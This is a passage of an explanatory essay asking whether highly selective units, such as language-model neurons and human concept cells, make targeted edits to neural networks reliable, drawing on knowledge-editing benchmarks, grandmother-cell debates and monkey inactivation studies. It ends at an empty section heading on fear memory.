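# Does the selectivity of single units make targeted edits to neural networks reliable?

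## What would make a selective unit a reliable handle for editing?

Some units in brains and artificial neural networks respond almost exclusively to one thing. Electrodes in the human temporal lobe have picked up cells that fire at photographs of one television host and at her written and spoken name, and some neurons in language models become active mainly at one word or topic. A unit's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one category than to everything else. An engineer who wants a model to stop producing a name, or to give a new answer about a fact, might silence, amplify or rewrite a highly selective unit that responds to it. Whether the rest of the model then works as before depends on what else the unit contributes to, which its selectivity does not measure.

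The word "unit" covers any single component that a researcher can measure and change: a brain cell, an artificial neuron or a learned feature.

### Units in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while feed-forward layers work on one token at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

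A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the classic design each neuron has two vectors that training has fixed, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call them its key and its value. The better the incoming stream matches the key, the more active the neuron becomes, and the neuron then adds its value to the stream in proportion to its activity. For an input x, keys k and values v, the layer's output (leaving out a constant term) is

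f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

where f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In the authors' illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the corresponding value makes "while" the likely next word.

Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. But a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. So even when people can name a neuron's pattern, the layer's output usually combines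 that neuron's contribution with those of many others.

Newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons, and turning one up does not always push the model the same way. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron compares the residual stream with two vectors, passes one of the results through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the two. The product can be positive or negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons detect with what they write in 12 models. Neurons in early and middle layers tend to add more of the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend to remove it. A neuron that removes what it detects may respond to the word "review" and make that word less likely,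 in which case silencing the neuron would make "review" more likely.

Directions in a network's activation space are also candidates for units, alongside neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generally treats a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, as such a direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, are a familiar example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", because one direction tracks gender.

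A feature coincides with a neuron only if its direction lies along that neuron's axis. There is some reason to expect this in a feed-forward layer, because the activation function f acts on each neuron separately. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because one could rotate all its axes and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. A unit in the stream is therefore a direction that researchers have to find, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Even in feed-forward layers, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

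### Three people, three cells

How much a single unit matters depends on the code it belongs to. Suppose three cells, each either active (1) or silent (0), are used to tell three people apart. In a localist code, each person has their own cell. In a distributed code, people share cells, and the pattern of activity identifies each person. A dash marks a deleted cell.

| | Own cell | Cell 1 deleted | Shared cells | Cell 1 deleted | Cell 2 deleted |
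|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | –00 | 110 | –10 | 1–0 |
| Ben | 010 | –10 | 101 | –01 | 1–1 |
| Cleo | 001 | –01 | 001 | –01 | 0–1 |

Deleting cell 1 from the localist code removes Ana and leaves Ben and Cleo unchanged, as an editor would hope. In the shared code, the same deletion makes Ben and Cleo indistinguishable, even though cell 1 never responded to Cleo, while Ana, to whom it did respond, still has a distinct pattern. Cell 2 in the shared code responds only to Ana, so a recording would show perfect selectivity, yet deleting it leaves all three people with distinct patterns.

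Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, order codes by the average fraction of units active at once. Localist codes, like a keyboard with one key per character, are at the low end. Dense codes, such as the shared code above, are at the other end, with about half the units active for any item. Sparse codes are in between. For example, ten cells with two active per person can represent 45 people, while a localist code can represent ten and an unrestricted code has 1,024 patterns. In this sparse code, each cell helps represent nine people. Deleting one cell weakens the representation of all nine but erases none, because each person keeps a different active cell, so no single deletion can target one person. Sparse and dense codes are both population codes, in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things.

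A grandmother cell is the unit of a localist code. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013), who believes that brains use such cells widely, quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's definition of one as a unit that stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. Several units can still stand for the same thing, and *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* points out that a localist network can hold several copies of each cell. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) calculates that duplicating units that work 99 per cent of the time raises reliability to 99.99 per cent, if they fail independently. But if a network had two cells for Ana, deleting one would change nothing, which would wrongly suggest to an editor that the cell had no part in representing her.

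### Changing activations and changing weights

An experimenter can change a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds to an activation or holds it at a chosen value. The model returns to its original behavior when the experimenter stops intervening.

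The other kind of intervention changes the weights. Its main form is knowledge editing, which aims to change a model's answer about a chosen fact. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, use the term "model editing" more broadly, to include methods that keep the original weights and add new components, such as a searchable store of edits or a few new neurons. These methods can be useful, but their success doesn't show that a unit already in the model is a good handle for editing.

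Zeroing a neuron's activation on every input has exactly the same effect as replacing its value vector with zeros, so steering and weight editing are equivalent for plain deletion. They differ when the aim is a new answer, because an experimenter can choose which inputs to steer, while a weight edit applies to all of them. Replacing a neuron's value vector v with v′ changes the layer's output by f(x·k)(v′ − v) for every input x. The side effects therefore depend on every input that activates the neuron, even weakly, and not just on the few that activate it most and were used to label it.

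A unit can respond to many inputs besides those that activate it most strongly. If units are simply on or off, the average fraction of units active per item equals the average fraction of items that activate a unit, as Foldiak and Endres note. Geva and colleagues found that 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. The average neuron in those layers was therefore active on roughly 10 to 50 per cent of inputs, whatever the 25 fragments that activated it most strongly had in common. Much of this activity may be too weak to matter, but a label based on the strongest responses doesn't show whether it is.

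### Five tests of an edit

Suppose an editor wants a model to name Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico, an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026). The edited model has to give her name when asked who the president is, and also when the question is reworded, such as "Who leads the Mexican government?" Its unrelated behaviour has to stay the same, so it should still say that the capital of France is Paris. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces these three criteria to the early work on editing, where they are called reliability, generalization and locality. Yao and colleagues define locality, also called specificity, as the share of unrelated inputs on which the edited model's output matches the original's. "Reliability" in this literature covers only the first criterion, but a reliable handle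 for editing has to meet all three.

The fourth test is whether the edit also changes the model's answers about facts that follow from it, which editing researchers call portability. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that has learned of a new US president and should also change its answer about which party the president belongs to. This test is in tension with the third. A change in another answer counts as propagation if it follows from the edit and as leakage if it does not. Nothing inside the network distinguishes the two, so someone has to decide which facts follow before the edit can be scored.

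Last, the edit should persist through further edits and further training. The default evaluation procedure that Yao and colleagues describe cannot detect whether it does, because the evaluator undoes each edit before making the next. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later training less well than facts the model learned in its original training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that retraining all the weights damages more edits than lighter methods do.

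An editing method can do well on one test and badly on another. Yao and colleagues compared methods on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. One of them, ROME, rewrites a feed-forward weight matrix. On a standard set of factual edits, ordinary fine-tuning of the layers that ROME targets made 99.9 per cent of the edits work and 97.5 per cent hold under rewording, but it left only 1 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged. KE, an early method in which a second network predicts the weight change, left 94 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged but made only 13 per cent of the edits work. (An editor that did nothing would leave every unrelated answer unchanged.) ROME scored 99.8, 86.6 and 93.6 per cent on these three tests, but only about 51 per cent on questions one step of reasoning away from the edited fact.

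These methods are old, but the measures are still used, and even the first can give inflated scores. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) objects to the common practice of feeding the model the correct tokens as it produces its answer. A model scored that way never has to recover from its own first wrong word, so the score overstates how usable the edit is.

### Reading, causing and editing

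Someone who finds a selective unit may want to make three claims about it, which discussions of where networks store knowledge often confuse. Representational localization means that the unit's activity shows, on new inputs, whether the text is about Ana. Causal localization means that intervening on the unit changes the network's behavior concerning Ana. Editable localization means that changing the weights there produces a good edit by the tests above.

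A unit can be selective without affecting behaviour, because a network need not use everything that an observer can read from it. In the shared code, suppose that all onward connections run from cells 1 and 3. Cell 2 is still a perfect sign of Ana, but changing it will not affect behaviour. An edit can also have no effect when the network does use the cell but has spare copies that can replace it. Nor does a unit's label predict the direction of its effect, since some neurons suppress the word they detect.

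The step from the second claim to the third fails for different reasons. Ablation can show that a network needs a unit to give some answer, even when the unit supplies only part of what that answer depends on and other answers depend on the same part. In the shared code, deleting cell 1 ruins the distinction between Ben and Cleo, but this doesn't show that cell 1 is the right place to edit the network's information about Ben, since any change to the cell's output also alters the signal for Ana. A reworded question may also reach the old answer through units that the editor never touched. And an intervention's success on the test prompts doesn't show how the changed weight will affect other inputs.

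The reverse inference also fails, because successfully editing a fact at a unit does not show that the unit stored it. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a layer that played no part in recalling a fact can still change the answer. T-Patcher, one of the methods compared by Yao and colleagues, trains one new neuron in the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it corrects. On GPT-J, 97 per cent of its edits worked on one set of facts and all of them worked on another. Those neurons did not exist when the model learned the facts, so they cannot be where the model had stored them.

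## Do brains contain grandmother cells?

The idea of a grandmother cell began as a joke about brain surgery. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) retells a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. A fictional Russian surgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encode his memory of his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. In the story, the operation is a perfect edit because the removed cells have no other function.

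At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units", cells late in sensory processing that respond to complex things such as faces. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, groups them with William James's "pontifical" neurons and Horace Barlow's "cardinal" cells. Barlow claimed in 1972 that few neurons are active at the upper levels of the brain's hierarchy and that each active one carries a lot of information. Both claims are true of sparse codes as well as localist ones.

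For decades, the evidence for grandmother cells was indirect. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges, and others further along respond to more complex shapes, which made it easy to imagine that cells at the end of the pathway respond to whole people.

### Recordings from epilepsy patients

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures start. During that time, the patient can take part in experiments. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Wires 40 micrometres thick run through the electrode and stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip, where each can pick up spikes from several neurons. Software sorts the spikes by shape to work out which neuron fired. When it cannot separate the neurons, researchers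 count the mixture as one "multi-unit". Surgeons choose the electrode sites on clinical grounds alone, and often choose the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory that includes the hippocampus.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). At screening, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. The researchers identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond, and a few hours later they presented three to eight different views of what each of those pictures showed. They counted a response only if a unit fired at least two spikes and its firing exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations.

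Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Rey and colleagues give 1 to 3 per cent as typical. One hippocampal unit fired about five spikes in response to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and stayed nearly silent for most of the 80 other pictures in the session, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, which have no visual feature in common. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so its activity matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

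This kind of invariance was uncommon. Fifty-one units, about 5 per cent of those recorded, responded consistently to different views of the same person or object, and eight responded selectively to a person or object and to the written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

Rey, Gori and colleagues later tested the invariance more strictly in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020). They presented three photographs of each person, the written name and the spoken name, 30 times each, and found 47 cases in which a unit responded to a person. The response held across photographs in 77 per cent of these cases, and also extended to both forms of the name in 28 per cent. Responses were nearly all-or-none, and for 28 of the 35 responsive units, a decoder could not identify from the spikes which photograph of the person the patient was seeing.

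The surrounding story also makes little difference to how these units respond. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), patients learned and then retold two different stories about the same person or place. Of 33 responsive units, 32 responded equally to both stories during learning, as did all 22 units that the researchers could follow during retelling. A decoder that used all the recorded units identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time but identified the story at about chance.

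### The sampling argument

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells. Eight of their invariant units responded to two different people or things, but this is weak evidence against grandmother cells because six of the eight were multi-units and may have mixed the spikes of two neurons. The ease with which they found responsive cells is stronger evidence. A session tests a few dozen of the roughly one billion cells in the medial temporal lobes, using about a hundred pictures, while a person can recognise tens of thousands of things. It would be very unlikely to find a responsive cell if each person or thing had only one.

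Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A typical session tested 42 units with 88 pictures. Each cell has an 88 in 10,000 chance of responding to one of the pictures, so a session should find 42 × 88/10,000, or about 0.37, responsive cells. The real sessions averaged 7.9. Duplicate cells would not explain the difference, because each duplicate would still respond to only one thing in 10,000. A localist could reply that familiar people have more duplicates than other things, and patients' cells do respond more often to personally relevant pictures. But to explain the result this way, the people and places in the pictures would need about 20 times as many cells as the average recognisable thing.

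Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They define sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. For a grandmother cell in a world of U things, a is 1/U, while in a fully distributed code it is 1/2. They began by treating every value of a as equally likely and used Bayes' rule to update on the data. If one cell responds to s of S pictures, the probability density of a becomes proportional to

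aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s.

A cell that responds to one picture in 100 therefore gives an estimate near 1 per cent, even if it would respond to nothing else. To correct for this, Waydo and colleagues analysed all the cells in a session together, because the silent cells are also evidence of how rare responses are.

Across 1,425 units, the resulting distribution peaks at 0.23 per cent and has a mean of 0.54 per cent. With a billion neurons, the peak implies a little over two million active neurons for each concept, and the mean implies about five million. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell with the mean value responds to between 50 and 150 of them. (The 2014 review by Rey and colleagues cites this analysis for fewer than a million neurons per concept, which does not match the original.)

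These figures depend on the assumptions. The mean rises to 1.2 per cent if the threshold for a response is three standard deviations instead of five. But Waydo and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds, because many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session and the pictures show familiar things. They also say the cells may belong to a memory system that tracks only a few hundred things at a time. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of those things, although millions of cells would still respond to each thing.

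### Which concepts share cells?

When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, those things are often related. One neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016), De Falco, Ison and colleagues tested whether such pairs are coincidences. They showed each of 49 patients about 100 pictures of people and places. Of the 260 single neurons that responded to at least one picture, 129 responded to more than one. Pairs of people or places that drove the same neuron were more closely associated than other pairs, as measured by how often web pages mention them together. One neuron responded to pictures of three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

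A neuron that responds to one picture has about a 4 per cent chance of also responding to a closely associated one, and about a 1 per cent chance or less of responding to an unrelated one. Rey and colleagues found in 2020 that the chance was 78 per cent for a second photograph of the same person.

Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021) asked in *When shared concept cells support associations* how much overlap a memory network can tolerate. If concepts drew 0.23 per cent of a billion neurons at random, each would have 2.3 million cells and any two would share about 5,000. At an overlap of 4 per cent, they share about 92,000. In the simplest version of the model, two concepts merge when they share more than 22 per cent of their cells, and recalling one then always recalls the other. Adding inhibition changes this limit, but the measured overlap is well below it in every version they report.

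If an editor could somehow identify every cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston and removed them all, the concept of Lisa Kudrow would therefore lose about 4 per cent of its cells, and the concepts of Aniston's other close associates would each lose a similar share. Removing one cell would take less than a millionth of the cells from each of perhaps a hundred concepts.

### Bowers's case for localist codes

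The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks that neuroscientists have dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In a 2009 article he argued that highly selective neurons are what localist models in psychology predict. On his account, a localist unit can respond to more than one thing. In a well-known localist model of reading, for example, the unit for "blur" also becomes partly active when the input is "blue". Bowers therefore distinguishes what a cell codes for from what makes it fire, some of which may be incidental. His review *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017) attributes the continued rejection of the theory partly to conceptual confusion.

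Bowers also argues that brains would need selective cells because people can keep several things in mind at once. In the shared code with three cells, Ana was 110, Ben 101 and Cleo 001. Thinking of Ana and Ben together activates all three cells, but so does thinking of Ana and Cleo, so the pattern doesn't show which pair it is. This ambiguity, called the superposition catastrophe, does not arise in the localist code, where Ana and Ben together give 110 and Ana and Cleo give 101. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and his co-authors trained a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into the network, to hold several words at once. The network learned highly selective units, which suggests that the same demand may have produced selective cells in the cortex.

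The argument is strong against dense codes, but it does not show that brains need grandmother cells. At the sparseness estimated for the medial temporal lobe, two concepts together activate less than half a per cent of the neurons. Even if a third, unrelated concept shares 1 per cent of its cells with each of them, about 98 per cent of its cells stay silent, so it is unlikely to be mistaken for one of the two. A sparse population code can avoid the catastrophe even though each cell helps represent dozens of things.

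In current research on artificial networks, "superposition" instead means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines the features as sparse and their directions as nearly at right angles. The scheme works because each feature is rarely active, so few are active together and their overlaps seldom matter. Bowers's catastrophe concerns the opposite situation, in which several patterns have to be active at once. But if many superposed features are active on the same input, their overlaps add up and can look like a feature that is not there.

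Garagnani (2024) argues in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* that standard feed-forward networks lack "cognitive superposition", the ability to keep several concepts active. Transformers partly avoid this problem because they keep a separate residual stream for each token, so two people mentioned in a text need not share one vector.

### The reply from Plaut and McClelland

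In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) defended distributed models against Bowers's 2009 article. They argue that he confuses a network's activity with its knowledge, which lies in the strengths of its connections. In the model of reading, only one unit's connections store the fact that "time" is a word, so removing that unit erases the fact from the model. But presenting "time" also activates the units for its letters, which many other words activate too. Localist knowledge can therefore produce distributed activity, so a recording of activity does not reveal how the brain stores knowledge.

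They also point out that showing a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. One study they discuss found a single neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces. The other 849 presumably respond to faces or features outside the test set, and the selective neuron might too.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate counts distinct things. If a cell that responds to 0.2 per cent of them responded to only one, the person's world could contain no more than 500 things, which they consider far too few. This argument is right if the cells belong to a system for recognising everything a person knows, but less decisive if the cells track only a few hundred things at a time, a possibility that Waydo and colleagues left open.

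Plaut and McClelland's broadest objection is that localist theories do not specify what counts as one thing. Someone who sees a new piece of toast cannot already have a cell for that piece. They might have a cell for toast in general, but toast varies in bread, browning and topping, and however finely a theory divides the category, a single unit will still cover some differences that sometimes matter. If they instead have a cell for every past piece of toast, they recognise a new piece through many of those cells together, which amounts to a distributed code. An editor who relies on single units has a similar problem, because changing a unit for toast is a poor way to change only what a network does with burnt toast.

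### Is a concept cell a grandmother cell?

Barwich and Asim Roy, the localist theorist, disagree about whether concept cells vindicate Lettvin's term. Barwich considers the grandmother cell a failed idea that never acquired a precise meaning, and thinks sparse coding explains the recordings better. Concept cells respond to more than one thing, and the links between those things seem to come from associative learning. Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells and grandmother cells share all their defining properties, including selectivity, abstraction and invariance across the senses. He adds that a single neuron's activity in a population code has, by definition, no meaning of its own, so a concept cell, whose activity does have a meaning, cannot belong to such a code.

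That conclusion depends on his definition. Cell 2 in the three-cell shared code responds only to Ana, so its activity has an obvious meaning, but it still belongs to a code in which people share cells. On Bowers's stricter definition, a grandmother cell plays no direct part in representing anything else, and listing the properties of concept cells does not show that they meet this condition. Roy also cites an estimate that 40 per cent of medial temporal cells are abstract. In the 2005 recordings, invariant units made up 39 per cent of the units that responded to something, not of all the cells recorded.

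More recent work disputes whether the cells represent concepts. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) describes recordings from patients who viewed 500 photographs of objects from 50 categories. The researchers used an artificial vision network to place each photograph in a space of visual features and concluded that a neuron responds to whatever falls within a certain region of that space. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) extends the account to a space built from recordings of the visual cortex. A cell of this kind could look dedicated to one person because no other picture in the session fell within its region.

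Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject an earlier study that made the same case for faces. They argue that many of its responses may have been false positives, because it showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response, and that the cells fired too late for visual perception. They also show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films, and they attribute this to a personal association. De Falco and colleagues had also found that visual similarity could not explain the pairs in their data, but they compared images pixel by pixel, which does not rule out the higher-level features that the rival account relies on. What links a cell's preferred pictures is therefore still disputed, but in both accounts one cell can respond to several people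 or things.

### When does a selective cell fire?

The pictures a concept cell responds to also depend on the patient's task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked patients questions such as "Bigger?" and then showed them two of four pictures in sequence. They identified 61 concept neurons, each of which responded to only one of the four pictures and more strongly to questions that named it. Of these, 33 also responded to other pictures when the task required comparing them with the preferred one. For example, a cell that preferred a tie fired at a strawberry shown after the tie, about 400 milliseconds later than its usual response. It did not fire at the strawberry when the patient only had to count red crosses or had to compare both pictures with a third object.

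The cell need not represent strawberries, since the patient had to think of the tie again to make the comparison, so a localist can accept the result. But it means that a cell's responses to pictures do not reveal every occasion on which the brain might use it, and silencing the tie cell could affect a judgement about a strawberry. Concept cells also become active again during sleep, when there is no picture. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports that this activity reflects the contents of an experience but not the order of events.

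A cell that responds to only one picture in a long session may still help represent many other things. Suppose every cell responds to 0.54 per cent of all concepts, or between about 50 and 150 of them. In a session with pictures of 88 different things, about 38 per cent of the cells would respond to at least one picture, and 78 per cent of those would respond to exactly one. A true grandmother cell would also respond to exactly one picture if its subject were in the set. An editor therefore cannot tell from the recording whether the cell stands for one person or helps represent a hundred concepts, and would need an experiment that silences or stimulates the cell to find out what removing it would change.

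## What happens when selective neurons in a brain are silenced or stimulated?

Experiments that silence or stimulate selective neurons are rare in people, because researchers need patients who already have electrodes in their brains. Most such experiments use monkeys or mice, and nearly all act on groups of neurons instead of single cells.

### Neurons that follow a choice without being needed for it

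In one such experiment, a monkey sits on a platform that moves it forward and slightly to the left or right. On other trials the platform stays still, and a moving field of dots on a screen gives the impression of the same movement. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report whether it was heading left or right. When the heading is close to straight ahead, the monkey sometimes gives different answers to identical movements, so researchers can check whether a neuron's firing varies with the answer. A neuron's choice correlation is the correlation between its response and the monkey's judgement over repeats of the same stimulus.

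Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, compared 129 neurons in a cortical area called MSTd with 88 in another called VIP. Neurons in the two areas distinguished headings about equally well, but those in VIP had much higher choice correlations, which suggested that the monkeys' decisions depended more on VIP. Yet inactivating VIP with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, left the monkeys' performance unchanged, while inactivating MSTd with the same drug impaired it. The original recordings and inactivations in VIP came from different monkeys, which might have explained the mismatch, so the team injected muscimol in another monkey at VIP sites where it had already found high choice correlations. The result was similar.

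In *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading perception*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) report 27 experiments on three monkeys. In each, they injected muscimol, which silences neurons, at two sites in this area (MSTd) in each hemisphere. The monkeys' visual threshold, the smallest deviation from straight ahead they could reliably judge by sight, roughly tripled. The threshold rose by only 11 to 19 per cent when they relied on their sense of balance, and both thresholds returned to normal within 36 hours. A single injection, which silences neurons up to about a millimetre away, had no significant effect. The researchers had to silence large parts of MSTd on both sides of the brain to impair the monkeys' judgements clearly.

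Neurons can have high choice correlations without influencing the choice, because their activity fluctuates together. Suppose the brain estimates the heading as a weighted sum of firing rates. The choice correlation of neuron k is then

Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / (σₖ √(wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights, Σ holds the covariances of the neurons' fluctuations, and σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k. The numerator depends on every neuron that fluctuates with neuron k, so Cₖ can be high even if the brain gives neuron k no weight at all. Take two neurons whose fluctuations have a correlation of 0.8, and a brain that reads only the first. Their choice correlations are 1 and 0.8, but silencing the second changes nothing.

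The correlation can also arise because the decision affects the neuron. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* separates sensory from decision-related activity in MSTd and VIP, and notes that the decision-related activity may come from top-down signals. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tested for such outside signals directly. They recorded from area MT in two monkeys judging motion and from area V4 in two monkeys judging shapes. They measured both spikes and the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many neurons and the input they receive. Muscimol stops the local neurons from firing, but part of the field potential persists because input keeps arriving from elsewhere.

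Inactivation made the monkeys' judgements worse, so both areas contribute to these tasks. Before inactivation, the strength of the field potential weakly predicted the monkeys' choices in two frequency bands, with scores of 0.521 for 70 to 150 hertz and 0.526 for 30 to 70 hertz, where 0.5 is chance. After inactivation, the score fell to 0.501 in the higher band but only to 0.521 in the lower band. The remaining lower-band signal cannot have influenced the choice through the local neurons, because they were silent. The loss of the higher-band signal is consistent with a causal role but is weaker evidence, because activity in that band closely follows local firing and could disappear with it even if it had no effect on the choice.

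### What an unchanged result can hide

It would be natural to conclude that the brain ignores VIP when it judges headings, but Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that this does not follow. They fitted two models of how the brain might combine the estimates from the two areas. In one of them, VIP's estimate has a variance of 45 and MSTd's a variance of 15, yet the brain gives VIP slightly more than half the weight. The variance of the combined estimate is then

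0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45 ≈ 17.

In one model, the brain gives VIP the most weight. Without VIP, it relies on MSTd alone and the variance is 15, so performance still hardly changes. Without MSTd, the variance rises to 45. In the other model, VIP gets only about a fifteenth of the weight. Both models fit the recordings and the inactivations, so we can't tell from these results whether the brain uses VIP heavily or hardly at all. The brain may also rely more on other areas once one is silenced.

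According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, electrical stimulation of VIP also failed to shift the monkeys' judgements. But *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* cites an earlier study that did support a causal role for VIP, and describes the question as not fully resolved.

Katz and colleagues found a similar dissociation between two other areas in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. According to their abstract, quoted in Bownds (2016), neurons in area LIP tracked the animals' choices closely and those in MT only weakly, yet inactivating MT severely impaired performance and inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on it. Inactivating LIP did change where the monkeys looked when they could choose freely, so an experimenter who tested only the motion task would have concluded that silencing LIP was harmless.

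### Stimulation depends on what else the neurons respond to

Stimulation can test whether extra activity in a group of neurons shifts behaviour in the direction their selectivity predicts. Most neurons in MT respond best to motion in one direction, and neighbouring neurons tend to be tuned to similar directions, so a weak current can activate a group that responds best to, say, upward motion. Many of these neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth.

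In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of the shared motion. Depth was irrelevant to the task. The researchers chose only sites that were strongly selective for direction, and presented the dots at a depth that activated each site well. Stimulating one site that was weakly selective for depth biased the monkey's reports as much as moving an extra 38.7 per cent of the dots in the neurons' preferred direction. Stimulating a site that was strongly selective for depth had no significant effect.

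In two of the three monkeys, the more selective a site was for depth, the less its stimulation affected judgements of direction, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.52. The researchers had not measured direction selectivity precisely at every site they stimulated, but in 571 separate recordings they found no sign that neurons selective for depth were worse at signalling direction. When one of these two monkeys later learned to judge depth instead, the pattern reversed, and stimulation had the largest effect at sites strongly selective for depth. The monkey apparently used different neurons for each task, although both groups carried information about direction.

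The third monkey showed no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.025. Stimulation often changed its judgements even at sites with strong selectivity for depth. This monkey also needed less shared motion than the others to judge direction, perhaps because it used more of the available neurons. If the same kind of neuron can matter in one monkey but not in another doing the same task, predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing both the neuron's selectivity and how the rest of the brain uses its activity.

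Stimulation can also fail to show that neurons matter. When Gu and colleagues stimulated 150 sites in MSTd, judgements of heading by sight shifted in the predicted direction at 110 of them, significantly so at 70. Judgements by balance shifted significantly at only 16 sites, and in the predicted direction at seven of those. Yet inactivation showed that MSTd contributes to both kinds of judgement. Stimulation probably had less effect on judgements by balance because neighbouring neurons have similar visual preferences but less similar balance preferences, so the current activates neurons that respond most to different headings, and their effects cancel out.

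### Erasing a fear memory

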